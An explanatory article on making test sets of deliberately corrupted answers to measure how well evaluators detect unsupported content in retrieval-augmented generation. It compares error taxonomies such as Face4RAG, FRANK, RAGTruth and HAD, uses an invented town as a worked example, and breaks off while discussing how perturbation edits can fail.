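# Building test sets of wrong answers to check evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation

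## Why evaluators are tested with answers made wrong on purpose

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. In the system it describes, a retriever searched Wikipedia, which the researchers had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, for the few passages closest to the question. A language model, called the generator, then received the question with a retrieved passage attached and wrote the answer. The method is now very widely used. For example, AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results, have more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

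A generator can use what it learned in training as well as the passages it receives. On one collection of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. They reasonably counted this in the system's favour, but it also means that a retrieval-augmented answer can include statements that are not in the retrieved documents.

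### Support and truth

Factual consistency means that the reference (the retrieved text) supports everything the answer says. The idea comes from research on automatic summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from fact checking. Fact checking compares a statement with everything people know, while a consistency check compares it with one source document, "without guarantee that the information is true".

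A small example helps here. Suppose that a retriever has returned this text about Arle, an invented town:

> In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses and 12 lorries. Buses mostly run in the centre, lorries on the ring road. Roadside soot fell 30% the next year, but a bridge closure had also cut traffic. A filter grant requires a safety inspection.

Someone asks what Arle has done about soot from heavy vehicles, what happened afterwards, and what a filter grant requires. A correct answer would be:

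> In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses, which mostly run in the centre, and to 12 lorries, which mostly run on the ring road. Roadside soot fell 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic. A filter grant requires a safety inspection.

And a wrong one:

In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses, which mostly run in the centre, and 12 lorries, which mostly run on the ring road. The filters cut roadside soot by 30% the next year. A filter grant requires a safety inspection.

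Every number in the wrong answer matches the reference, but the word "made" credits the filters with the whole drop in soot. The reference mentions the filters, the drop and the closed bridge, but doesn't establish how much of the drop came from the filters. If they caused all of it, as a study in another document might show, the answer would be true but still inconsistent with this reference. Similarly, if the town had equipped 45 buses and the reference had the number wrong, the correct answer above would be factually false but still consistent with the reference.

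*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of tests for this kind of error, distinguishes between evidence that supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. An answer is factually consistent only if the evidence supports every statement in it.

Linked sources often do not fully support correct answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports an analysis of AI Overviews in which the linked websites did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. The article also describes a wrong answer that linked to a source with the correct information. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

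Whether a true but unsupported statement should count as an error is partly a matter of choice. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count it as one in *RAGTruth*, a large collection of retrieval-augmented answers with human labels. One of their examples is the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the reference doesn't mention this. Their reason is that language models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training has gone out of date, but they tag these statements separately so that others can decide differently. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) also count an unverifiable statement as an error in *Face4RAG*, a test set of Chinese answers, even if the statement happens to be correct. The grading instructions in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by contrast, accept background information that does not contradict the search results. An evaluator built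 to accept such information will do badly on labels made under the stricter rule, even if it reads the text correctly.

### Why the evaluator needs a test of its own

An evaluator takes the reference and the answer, usually with the question, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be accept or reject, or a score that the user converts to accept or reject by setting a threshold. Some evaluators are small classifiers trained for the task. Others, known as judges, are large language models given a prompt. Many evaluators first split the answer into smaller statements and reject the whole answer if any statement fails.

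Companies and researchers use these verdicts to rank and train language models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Vectara has ranked more than 130 models by how often its own evaluator finds unsupported content in their summaries. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses the verdict as a training reward. Errors that the evaluator misses then do lasting damage, because a model that earns full reward for answers with invented causes is not trained to stop inventing them.

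Evaluators' verdicts also come up in public disputes. Google rejected an analysis of AI Overviews that relied on an evaluator named HallOumi. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson complained that it "uses one AI to grade another". Nearly all large-scale checking now works this way, so the objection is incomplete without evidence of how often the grader errs, and on what.

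Evaluators' error rates can be high. Tamber and colleagues compared a range of evaluators with human labels on four collections of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries that an evaluator rejects and the share of consistent summaries that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. No existing evaluator averaged 78% or more, and the best results came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

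An evaluator with a score like that can make a much better system look only slightly better. For example, an evaluator might reject 78% of inconsistent answers (its detection rate) and 22% of consistent ones (its false-alarm rate). If a system gets 11 answers in 100 wrong, the evaluator will reject about 9 of those and about 20 of the 89 good answers, and so report an error rate of about 28%. For a better system that gets only 5 in 100 wrong, it will report about 25%. The second system makes fewer than half as many errors, but its reported error rate is only about 3 percentage points lower. For both systems, most of the rejected answers are good.

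This assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are spread evenly across kinds of error, which may not be true. If the evaluator overlooks false causes, a system that often states them will rank too high. A single accuracy figure would hide this problem. Finding it requires answers already known to be wrong, with a record of what is wrong with each.

### Three sources of wrong answers

Belikova and Rykov sort test sets by how the errors got into them. Natural errors are the ones models make while doing their ordinary task. Collecting them for Arle means giving several models the question and the reference, then having people read the answers. RAGTruth is a set of this kind.

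Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but a researcher sets up the conditions to make it fail. The researcher might delete the clause about the closed bridge, let the model answer from what remains, and check the answer against the full text. The PsiloQA test set does roughly this, withholding context that its questions require. Another test set, HaluEval-Wild, selects real user queries that a model is likely to get wrong.

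Synthetic errors are errors that a person or program inserts directly. The wrong answer about Arle is synthetic because it was made by changing one sentence of the correct answer. The correct answer is called the seed answer, the change is called a perturbation, and the result is called a negative sample, which an evaluator should reject. A positive sample is a consistent answer, which an evaluator should accept.

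These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) present TRIVIA+, a test set whose errors they describe as organic. To get enough errors, they first put questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the known correct answer. They then put the same questions to two other models and left the answers unaltered. Of the 3,224 samples, 35% contained errors. But they had chosen questions on which a strong model already looked likely to fail. Belikova and Rykov's middle category covers selecting conditions as well as changing them, so TRIVIA+ arguably belongs there.

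### The case for making the errors

Natural errors are what an evaluator must detect in use, but better models make fewer of them, so collecting enough for a test set takes longer. In RAGTruth, six models answered the same 989 questions from retrieved passages. Llama-2-7B, a small model, produced 510 answers with at least one error, and GPT-4 produced 48. At GPT-4's rate, anyone who wanted 100 wrong answers would have to check about 2,000. Errors have continued since then. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims in spring 2026.

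The shortage is much worse for particular kinds of error. Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 natural answers from six models, and about 440 were inconsistent with their references. Only 6.96% of those, or about 31 answers, involved a logical error such as a false cause. Xu and colleagues divide logical errors into four types, which leaves perhaps eight examples of each, too few to tell whether an evaluator catches reversed causes half the time or nearly always.

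Labelling is also slow and expensive. Niu and colleagues hired annotators with relevant degrees at $25 an hour, had two of them read every answer independently, and added a third review when the two differed considerably. The pairs agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, and 78.8% on which words were wrong. Kryściński and colleagues had tried cheaper crowdworkers but given up because the labels were too unreliable. References have also grown longer, up to 94,000 characters in TRIVIA+, and an annotator has to search the whole reference before marking a statement as unsupported. With a perturbation, whoever makes the edit knows the intended error before the wrong answer exists, so most of the labelling is done in advance, though people still have to check that the edit worked.

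Xu and colleagues put the most emphasis on the remaining argument, that models make different kinds of errors. In their natural set, content with no basis in the reference made up 77.91% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 57.81% for the Chinese model Qwen. Logical errors made up a larger share of Qwen's errors than of GPT-4's, at 9.38%. Tuning an evaluator on GPT-4's answers would expose it to few logical errors, so it might miss those in Qwen's answers.

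The shares behind this argument rest on small numbers. Each model gave 200 answers, on average about 73 of them wrong, so 9.38% is a handful of cases. Xu and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to tune an evaluator on one model's errors and try it on another's, but their results contain some indirect support. On Alpaca2's answers, the evaluator FActScore was right 63.0% of the time and the evaluator FELM 55.6%. On Qwen's answers, FELM did better, with 60.0% against FActScore's 51.5%. Anyone who had chosen between the two on Alpaca2's answers alone would have picked the worse one for Qwen. However, the evaluator that Xu and colleagues built came first on all six models, so the choice of model does not always matter this much.

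Test-makers who construct errors can choose how many examples of each type to include, regardless of which errors a particular model tends to make. But constructed errors may not resemble the ones models really make, and Chen and colleagues argue that the constructed ones are easier to detect.

### From summaries to retrieved documents

Researchers first used constructed errors to train evaluators. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues changed sentences from news articles using simple rules, such as swapping a name or a number, to produce about a million right and wrong examples. They trained an evaluator, FactCC, on these examples but tested it on 503 sentences that summarisation models had written and the researchers had labelled by hand.

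Deliberate errors, first used to train evaluators, were soon used to test them. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *Can We Trust the Judges?* GO FIGURE, from 2021, added errors to correct summaries to test whether an evaluator's score fell as the errors accumulated. The score sometimes rose with ROUGE, a common measure that counts shared words. AdvFact, from the same year, used targeted edits to build 24 test sets. For BUMP, in 2023, people wrote 889 pairs of summaries by hand, with the two summaries in each pair differing by a single error of one of seven types. Gharsallah and colleagues corrupt answers to questions instead of summaries, but they have the evaluator compare each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than finding support in retrieved passages.

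Face4RAG brought typed errors to retrieval-augmented answers in 2024. Xu and colleagues took their nine error types from the reading comprehension questions in China's college entrance examination, whose writers have long practised writing statements that almost match a text. The synthetic part of the set has 1,299 answers, about 70% of them negative samples. Because the researchers chose the mix of errors, this part cannot be used to measure how much a given weakness matters in practice, so they added 1,200 natural answers from six models for that purpose.

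## The three families of error and their nine types

### Where the types come from

In China's university entrance examination, candidates read a passage and decide which of several statements about it are correct. *Extract, Integrate, Compete* (2021) presents a set of such questions for testing computer programs. Answering them mainly requires gathering evidence from different parts of a long article and noticing subtle differences between similar statements. Xu and colleagues, who took Face4RAG's error types from this examination, consider answering such questions essentially the same task as judging a retrieval-augmented answer.

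One example from Xu and colleagues uses a passage about blue-and-white porcelain in the Ming dynasty. According to the passage, a blending of Chinese and foreign civilisations took Chinese porcelain from one colour to many, and the porcelain illustrates society's wider move from uniformity to diversity. In one of the wrong statements, the new porcelain drives society towards diversity. The porcelain and the social change both appear in the passage, but the porcelain is an example of the change there, not its cause. They label this error causal confusion. In another wrong statement, the development of porcelain is unrelated to foreign cultures, which they label a contradiction.

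Errors on this examination can be sorted in more than one way. In *Overview of CCL23-Eval Task 9*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe a competition based on the same examination, for which they altered questions in four ways: by keyword, line of reasoning, time and place, and causal relation. Their scheme puts errors of time and place in one category, whereas Xu and colleagues spread them across several types. Only eight of the competition's 29 registered teams submitted results, which the organisers attributed to its difficulty.

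An examination passage is also a single edited text, while a reference often combines passages from several documents, which may disagree. If one document gave 40 buses for Arle and another gave 45, an answer with either number would match one document and conflict with the other. Face4RAG's definitions don't cover this case.

### The nine types

Face4RAG groups errors into three families. A hallucination error is content with no source in the reference. A knowledge error misstates something that the reference does cover. A logical error connects facts in a way that the reference does not support.

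The table defines the nine types and gives a wrong version of one sentence from the correct answer about Arle. The other two sentences of the answer stay as they were.

| Family | Type | What goes wrong | Wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Hallucination | The answer includes content that has no source in the reference, even if it is true | A filter grant requires a safety inspection and covers half the cost. |
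| Knowledge | Contradiction | A statement conflicts with the reference | Roadside soot rose 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic. |
| Knowledge | Entity inversion | Two items from the reference trade places | In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 12 buses, which mostly run in the centre, and to 40 lorries, which mostly run on the ring road. |
| Knowledge | Conflation | The answer merges items that the reference keeps apart | In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses and 12 lorries, all of which mostly run in the centre and on the ring road. |
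| Knowledge | Conceptual substitution | A different concept, possibly a related one, replaces the original | Roadside carbon dioxide fell 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic. |
| Logical | Overgeneralisation | A specific detail becomes a claim about a broader group | Roadside pollution fell 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic. |
| Logical | Causal confusion | The answer reverses cause and effect, or adds a cause | The filters cut roadside soot by 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic. |
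| Logical | Confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions | Something required becomes something that is enough | A safety inspection is enough to get a filter grant. |
| Logical | False inclusion | One thing becomes a part or an example of another | A filter grant includes a safety inspection. |

The confusion of conditions is easiest to see in symbols. Let G stand for "a vehicle gets a filter grant" and I for "the vehicle has had a safety inspection". The reference supports G → I, which means every vehicle with a grant has had an inspection. The wrong sentence is I → G, which means every inspected vehicle gets a grant. Under the reference, a vehicle could pass the inspection and still get nothing, perhaps because it is too old or the money has run out.

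False inclusion can be just as small an edit. In Xu and colleagues' example, the original text lists three benefits of exercise: a fitter heart and lungs, greater muscle endurance and more resistance to fatigue. The wrong version inserts "such as" after the first benefit, which makes muscle endurance a form of heart and lung fitness. An evaluator that only checks whether exercise has each of the three benefits will miss the error.

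The synthetic part of Face4RAG has a tenth class, "other logical fallacy", for faulty connections that fit none of the four logical types. It has no further definition and consists of whatever GPT-4 produced when asked for any kind of logical error.

### Where the types overlap

Several of Xu and colleagues' examples could be classified as a different type of error. To illustrate overgeneralisation, they change "spiders" to "insects" in the statement that the spiders people usually see come out at night. This broadens the claim if "insects" includes spiders, as it may in everyday speech. But in biology spiders are not insects, so the edit replaces one group of animals with another, which is conceptual substitution.

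The two types differ in whether the new term covers the old one. Changing "soot" to "pollution" is overgeneralisation because pollution includes soot, while changing it to "carbon dioxide" is substitution because carbon dioxide does not. The type of error in the spider example depends on which definition of an insect the annotator uses, and "animals" would have avoided the problem.

The example for conditions has a different flaw. The original text says a scholarship requires excellent grades, good character and participation in social practice activities. In the wrong version, students with excellent grades and good character can receive it. This turns requirements into a guarantee and drops one of them. Only the first change makes the sentence inconsistent with the original text. "Students need excellent grades and good character" also leaves out the third requirement, but the original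 text fully supports it. The label is therefore right, but an evaluator could reject the sentence merely because a requirement is missing, without noticing the faulty logic.

The first wrong answer about Arle, in the previous section, had the same weakness. It attributed the drop in soot to the filters and also left out the bridge closure. The version in the table mentions the closure, so the false cause is its only error.

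Contradiction is defined so broadly that it overlaps with neighbouring types. If Arle equipped 40 buses, an answer of 12 contradicts the reference, whether or not the number came from the lorries. Xu and colleagues' example of contradiction also shows the overlap. In the English translation, the only change is that the vitamins and minerals in energy drinks induce fatigue instead of eliminating it. The Chinese version also replaces "vitamins" with "elements" and "minerals" with "microorganisms". These are conceptual substitutions, and an evaluator could catch them without understanding the claim about fatigue.

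Conflation can resemble overgeneralisation. In a passage about sunscreen, inorganic chemicals reflect or scatter light, and organic ones absorb ultraviolet rays. In Xu and colleagues' wrong version, both kinds do both. Each property now applies to a wider group, which fits the definition of overgeneralisation. The error is classed as conflation because it merges two statements from the original, whereas an overgeneralisation broadens one.

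The definitions set no order of precedence, but three questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Are the facts all in the reference, with only a cause, a condition or an inclusion between them wrong? Then the error belongs to the logical type for that relation.
2. Does the wrong content distort a particular statement in the reference? If items have traded places, it is entity inversion; if two statements have merged, conflation; if a term has widened, overgeneralisation; if another concept has replaced the original, conceptual substitution. Anything else is contradiction.
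3. If neither applies, it is a hallucination.

Overgeneralisation comes under the second question, among the knowledge errors, although Xu and colleagues class it as logical. An evaluator can often find an overgeneralisation by comparing a single statement with the reference, but to find a false cause it has to examine how two statements are connected.

People also disagree more about the type of an error than about whether there is one. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had three crowdworkers label each of 4,942 sentences from automatic summaries. Agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.58 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For sentences that all three said contained an error, agreement on its type was only 0.39.

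Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, found a similar gap with 20 trained students. Agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. Test-makers who construct the errors themselves won't see this disagreement unless other people classify the same answers independently.

### How other taxonomies sort the same errors

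Pagnoni and colleagues derived the seven error types in their FRANK taxonomy from linguistic theory. Three concern a single statement. A predicate error is a wrong verb or relation, an entity error is a wrong main participant, and a circumstance error is a wrong time, place or manner. Two concern links between statements. A coreference error is a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing, and a discourse link error is a wrong connection between statements. The other two types cover statements with no basis in the article and grammar so bad that a sentence loses its meaning.

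FRANK's discourse link error is the nearest equivalent to causal confusion, but it also includes events in the wrong order. In one example, scientists have to complete successful human trials of a vaccine before sequencing the DNA of the virus, but in the source text the sequencing comes first. Face4RAG has no type for errors in chronological order. It also has none for pronoun or grammar errors, which would make poor examination questions.

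RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues, sorts errors into four categories according to whether they conflict with the reference or have no basis in it, and whether they are evident or subtle. In one example, the reference is a report that rescuers sent about 500 injured people to Kathmandu, most of them by road. A model's claim that rescuers airlifted the 500 is an evident conflict. Changing "disparaging" to "disqualified" in a description of trademark law is a subtle conflict. If a recipe calls for onions and the model writes "cooked onions", the added word is subtle baseless information.

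Face4RAG's type labels do not record whether an error is evident or subtle. That information could help explain why evaluators miss particular errors, but the distinction is a matter of judgement. Niu and colleagues class one restaurant's invented delivery service as evident and the invented hours of another's happy hour, 4 pm to 7 pm, as subtle, though the opposite labels would be just as easy to defend.

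RAGTruth has no category for logical errors. The false cause in the Arle answer would probably count as subtle baseless information, because Niu and colleagues include inferred details and insights in that category. The cooked onions would get the same label, so an evaluator's score on that category would not show which of the two errors it had missed.

Mishra and colleagues deliberately exclude errors of common-sense, numerical and logical reasoning from FAVA, their taxonomy and evaluator, as they note in a footnote. They also define its six types by comparing a statement with what a web search finds instead of a given reference. Three types cover statements that the evidence contradicts, depending on whether one entity, one relation or a whole sentence is wrong. The other three are invented things, such as a "famous airplane kick" by the footballer Lionel Messi; subjective claims, such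 as that he is the best player in the world; and statements that the search can neither confirm nor refute, such as that he enjoys singing to his family.

Face4RAG would treat all three of these as hallucinations if the reference didn't mention them. It would also treat a true statement as a hallucination if the reference lacked it, whereas FAVA doesn't count the statement as an error if a web search confirms it.

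The longest of these lists is in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the group that made Face4RAG). *HAD* assembles 11 categories from earlier research to cover tasks from summarising to writing poems. Four concern facts about the world: a wrong fact, a wrong inference from several facts, an invented entity, and an invented claim about a real one. Four concern the instructions or the coherence of the output: doing the wrong task, ignoring a requirement such as length, self-contradiction, and repetitive or disjointed text. The other three concern the relation between an answer and its source: contradiction with the input, baseless information, and omission.

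HAD also gives criteria for telling similar categories apart, which few taxonomies do. A contradiction must be refutable from the input alone, while baseless information must be absent from the input and not conflict with it. These criteria are easy to apply, but they sort some errors differently from Face4RAG. Face4RAG's example of conceptual substitution changes a growing interest in a "balanced diet" to one in the "organic quality" of people's diets. The original text does not refute this, because people could be interested in both, so under HAD's criteria it is baseless information.

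HAD mentions faulty logic in two categories. It puts flawed reasoning under contradiction within the output, and reversed causes under wrong inference from facts, which is judged against knowledge of the world. Both categories require the output to be consistent with the input, so neither fits a false cause that conflicts with a reference. A false cause is therefore classed as a contradiction if the reference rules it out, and as baseless information if it doesn't.

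The next table shows the closest matches for each of Face4RAG's types. Most are approximate.

| Face4RAG | FRANK | RAGTruth | FAVA | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Out of article | Baseless information | Invented, subjective or unverifiable | Baseless information |
| Contradiction | Predicate, entity or circumstance | Conflict | Entity, relation or sentence | Contradiction with input |
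| Entity inversion | Entity or circumstance | Conflict | Entity or relation | Contradiction with input |
| Conflation | No single match | Conflict | No single match | Contradiction with input |
| Conceptual substitution | Predicate or entity | Subtle conflict | Entity or relation | Contradiction with input or baseless information |
| Overgeneralisation | No clear match | Subtle, of either kind | No clear match | Usually baseless information |
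| Causal confusion | Discourse link | Conflict if reversed, baseless if added | Out of scope | Contradiction with input if reversed, baseless if added |
| Conditions and false inclusion | Discourse link, loosely | Usually subtle baseless information | Out of scope | Usually baseless information |

Even when two taxonomies both cover an error, they may label it differently. Suppose an answer says that Messi acquired the club PSG, when PSG acquired him. Mishra and colleagues use this as an example of a relation error. Pagnoni and colleagues would call it an entity error, since they explicitly include cases where the participants are swapped. In Face4RAG it would be entity inversion. Two evaluators' scores on "entity errors" from different test sets may therefore measure different things. Belikova and Rykov, who compare many such schemes, describe the matches between them as many-to-many.

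Belikova and Rykov's comparison also shows that some earlier schemes had categories for the kind of errors in Face4RAG's logical family, although Xu and colleagues write that earlier evaluation methods did not study them. FRANK had discourse links in 2021, and the test set FELM had "reasoning errors" in 2023. TofuEval, on dialogue summaries, and DiaHalu, on conversations, both from 2024, also have a reasoning category. But each of these schemes puts most faulty reasoning under one heading. Xu and colleagues divided it into named types and built examples of each, so their test can show whether an evaluator that catches false causes also catches false conditions.

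### Is the list complete?

Xu and colleagues had people classify the errors in their natural answers, with the label "other errors" for any that did not fit. They conclude that the taxonomy is comprehensive and complete because annotators used that label for only 0.23% of the inconsistent answers. There were about 440 inconsistent answers, so 0.23% is a single answer. Pagnoni and colleagues made the same argument for FRANK, where about 1% of errors were labeled "other". Their breakdown leaves out the sentences for which all three annotators chose different categories, and those sentences probably fit the scheme worst.

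A low figure was almost guaranteed, because evidence that does not support a statement either contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. Face4RAG defines contradiction broadly enough to cover every contradicted statement, and hallucination broadly enough to cover every undetermined one. Annotators could therefore always find a label, even if the other seven types were badly chosen. RAGTruth's simple division into conflict and baseless information would also produce a low figure. Better evidence for the finer types would be that independent annotators agree on them, or that some are much harder for evaluators to detect than others.

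Xu and colleagues added a tenth class, "other logical fallacy", which implies that their four logical types are incomplete. Suppose an answer stated that Arle fitted its filters after roadside soot had fallen by 30%. The order of events is wrong, but the answer makes no claim about causes, conditions or inclusion. It would have to be labelled either a contradiction or an "other logical fallacy". Annotators gave none of the natural answers the "other" label. Models may rarely make such errors, or annotators may have put them under a broader type that also fitted.

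### Failures outside the definition

Every error type in Face4RAG is a way of stating something the reference does not support. An answer can avoid all of these errors and still be useless. For example, a system might answer the question about Arle by saying only that lorries mostly run on the ring road. The reference fully supports this, so the answer is factually consistent, but it is incomplete and irrelevant.

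An answer can mislead by omission even when all its statements are correct. For example, "In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses and 12 lorries. Roadside soot fell 30% the next year" contains no false statement and no explicit causal claim. Most readers will still conclude that the filters worked, and the answer omits the one fact that would make them hesitate, the bridge closure. An evaluator of factual consistency should accept this answer, but HAD's omission category would cover it, at least for tasks that require a complete account of the source.

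Refusals are harder to classify. A system that replies "I can't answer that" has asserted nothing about Arle, so its reply is clearly consistent with the reference. The reply "The documents do not mention what a grant requires" is equally unhelpful, but it makes a false statement about the documents, so an evaluator could reasonably reject it as a contradiction.

Other failures happen before the model writes anything. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2026) sort errors by the part of the system that caused them. Their test system cuts documents into passages (chunking), fetches the passages closest to the question (retrieval), uses a second model to reorder them and pass on only the best (reranking), and uses a language model to write the answer (generation). They describe 16 types of error across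 these four stages and, unlike Xu and colleagues, state that their list is not exhaustive.

One of their examples asks which platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The document names an online booking platform, but the system had cut the text just after that sentence, so the passage it used began with "The launch of this user-friendly platform". The model answered that the platform "is not specified", which is correct for the passage it received but wrong for the whole document. An evaluator that receives only the retrieved text as its reference cannot find the error.

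In another example, the question is which of two convicted people received the longer sentence. The system retrieved the passage giving the first person's sentence, eight years, but ranked it too low to pass to the model. The generated answer was that the first person's sentence did not appear in the context and that the second person's, four years, was longer. The reranking failure led to an inconsistent answer, because nothing in the passages the model received supported the comparison. An answer can therefore have both a cause in Leung and colleagues' scheme and a type in Face4RAG. An annotator can find the type from the answer and the reference alone, but finding the cause requires looking at what each stage of the system produced.

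Some of their generation errors correspond to Face4RAG's types. Fabricated content is a hallucination, and misinterpretation would usually be a knowledge error. Abstention failure means answering when the system should have declined. In their example, the model was asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The passages contained nothing about fundraising, but the model replied that the company had raised no funds. This reply would also be a hallucination in Face4RAG. Face4RAG has no equivalent for two other errors, which are incomplete answers and answers to a different question, such as giving the length of a prison sentence when the user asked about the facts of the crime.

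Leung and colleagues traced 377 wrong answers by hand to the earliest stage that went wrong. Retrieval accounted for 161, generation for 93, chunking for 77 and reranking for 46, so about a quarter of the errors began with the model that wrote the answer. That proportion depends heavily on the system, which the researchers had not tuned closely to the task. When they split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. The share due to generation rose from 32.7% to 53.9%, because better retrieval removed many of the other failures. These shares come from an automatic classifier that agreed with people about the stage only 57.8% of the time.

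## Turning a correct answer into one with a chosen error

Every perturbation starts from four things: a reference R, a seed answer a that R supports, an error type t, and a place p in the answer where the error will go. The perturbation f turns them into a wrong answer a′:

a′ = f(R, a, t, p)

The edit changes only the answer, but the editor has to read the reference too. An entity inversion needs two items that the reference treats differently, and an invented detail must not appear anywhere in the retrieved text. The editor also has to check that R supports all of a in the seed, because otherwise a′ contains an error that nobody chose or recorded.

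Recording *p* is useful because it lets a user check whether an evaluator flagged the error or something harmless nearby. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which injects errors into factual texts and agent records, labels the altered words as well as the whole sample.

### What a good edit has to satisfy

Xu and colleagues modelled their prompts for Face4RAG on work with a different purpose. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model gives a true sentence a higher probability than three false versions of it. Each false version had to contain a false claim, be grammatical and differ from the original by only a few words. Otherwise a model could pick out the true sentence by its style.

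They also wanted the false versions to be internally consistent. Suppose a couple "got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017". Changing 2017 to 2009 makes the sentence false, but anyone can see that without a source, because people don't divorce before they marry.

For a test set with typed errors, these requirements become three conditions:

1. The target error is present. The reference does not support the answer at p, and the error there is of type t.
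2. Nothing else changes. Every other statement keeps its meaning, and the reference still supports it.
3. The text stays fluent and does not contradict itself.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. If someone changes 2023 to 2021 in the first sentence of the Arle answer, the second sentence also becomes wrong, because "the next year" then means 2022.

Muhlgay and colleagues checked fluency automatically with GPT-2, a small language model. They compared the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the false version c with that of the original c⁺, and kept c only if

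log p(c) / |c| > log p(c⁺) / |c⁺| − 0.2

where |c| is the length in tokens. To check that the error was present, they used a classifier that estimates whether one text contradicts another, and usually required a probability above 0.6. That works for contradictions. It would throw out many hallucination errors, such as the claim that an Arle filter grant covers half the cost, because the original text doesn't contradict them.

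### How Face4RAG's wrong answers came about

Face4RAG takes its seeds from WebCPM, a Chinese collection of questions with long answers based on web searches. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the answers using a separate prompt for each error type, with directions and worked examples. GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning about the change along with the new answer, as a check that it was making the intended kind of change. Muhlgay and colleagues had earlier used a shorter version of this idea, in which the model listed its planned edits, such as "his" to "her", before writing the sentence. This encouraged it to keep the edits small.

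Hallucination errors have three levels of difficulty. The easiest answers are off topic, such as an Arle answer that describes the town's cheese fair. Answers at the middle level are on topic but have no basis in the reference, for example "The filters have ceramic cores and last about five years." The hardest answers mix supported and unsupported content, as in "A filter grant requires a safety inspection and covers half the cost." The reference supports only the inspection, but an evaluator may find it there and accept the whole sentence.

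An off-topic answer is hardly a perturbation, since it keeps little or nothing of the seed. A program that only compared vocabulary could reject it. Xu and colleagues report one detection rate for all three levels together, so a high rate may come largely from the easy cases.

For a word-level contradiction, GPT-4 picks words in the answer and replaces them with their opposites, so that soot "rose" instead of "fell". For a sentence-level contradiction, it writes a new answer whose meaning conflicts with the reference, such as "Arle has never fitted filters to its buses or lorries, and roadside soot keeps rising." The sentence-level method abandons the second condition entirely. The prompt for "other logical fallacy" does not even specify where GPT-4 should put the error.

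GPT-4 also produced many of the positive samples, by replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing answers or summarising references. Xu and colleagues did this for variety, but it also makes the wrong answers harder to identify by style than if GPT-4 had rewritten only those.

Some seeds have no place for a given error. The Arle answer states only one condition, the safety inspection, so it has only one place to confuse a necessary condition with a sufficient one, and an answer that lists dates may have none. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in research papers, specifies which error types each kind of passage may receive. Muhlgay and colleagues used simple rules to match prompts to suitable sentences. Even so, 42.8% of the edits they checked from Wikipedia had a wrong entity and only 3.2% had a wrong link between statements.

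Face4RAG is similarly uneven. The percentages in Xu and colleagues' results imply that the finished set has 199 hallucinations and 162 entity inversions, but only 41 false inclusions and 28 causal confusions. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps few seeds had suitable relations, or the 12 people who checked the answers rejected more of the logical edits.

### One edit, from prompt to output

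A prompt for causal confusion in the Arle answer could look like this. It follows Face4RAG's pattern and adapts an example that Xu and colleagues give for this type:

> Causal confusion means reversing a cause and its effect, or adding a cause that the reference does not give. For example, "As information technology develops, big data is finding more uses" becomes "Big data is finding more uses, which has made information technology develop". Put one error of this kind into the second sentence of the answer below. First explain which relation you will change and why the reference does not support the new one. Keep all other facts as they are.

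The reference and the seed answer follow. A good piece of reasoning would note that crediting the filters with the drop adds a relation that the reference does not give, and that the bridge closure has to stay in the sentence. The model then writes:

> The filters cut roadside soot by 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic.

Only the causal claim is new and the sentence reads normally, so this edit meets all three conditions.

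### Three ways the edit can fail

The same prompt could also produce this sentence:

> Roadside soot fell 30% in the year after Arle fitted the filters, when a bridge closure also cut traffic.

The answer suggests a cause but states only the order of events, which the reference supports. If the sample keeps its "negative" label, an evaluator that judges the answer correctly is marked wrong.

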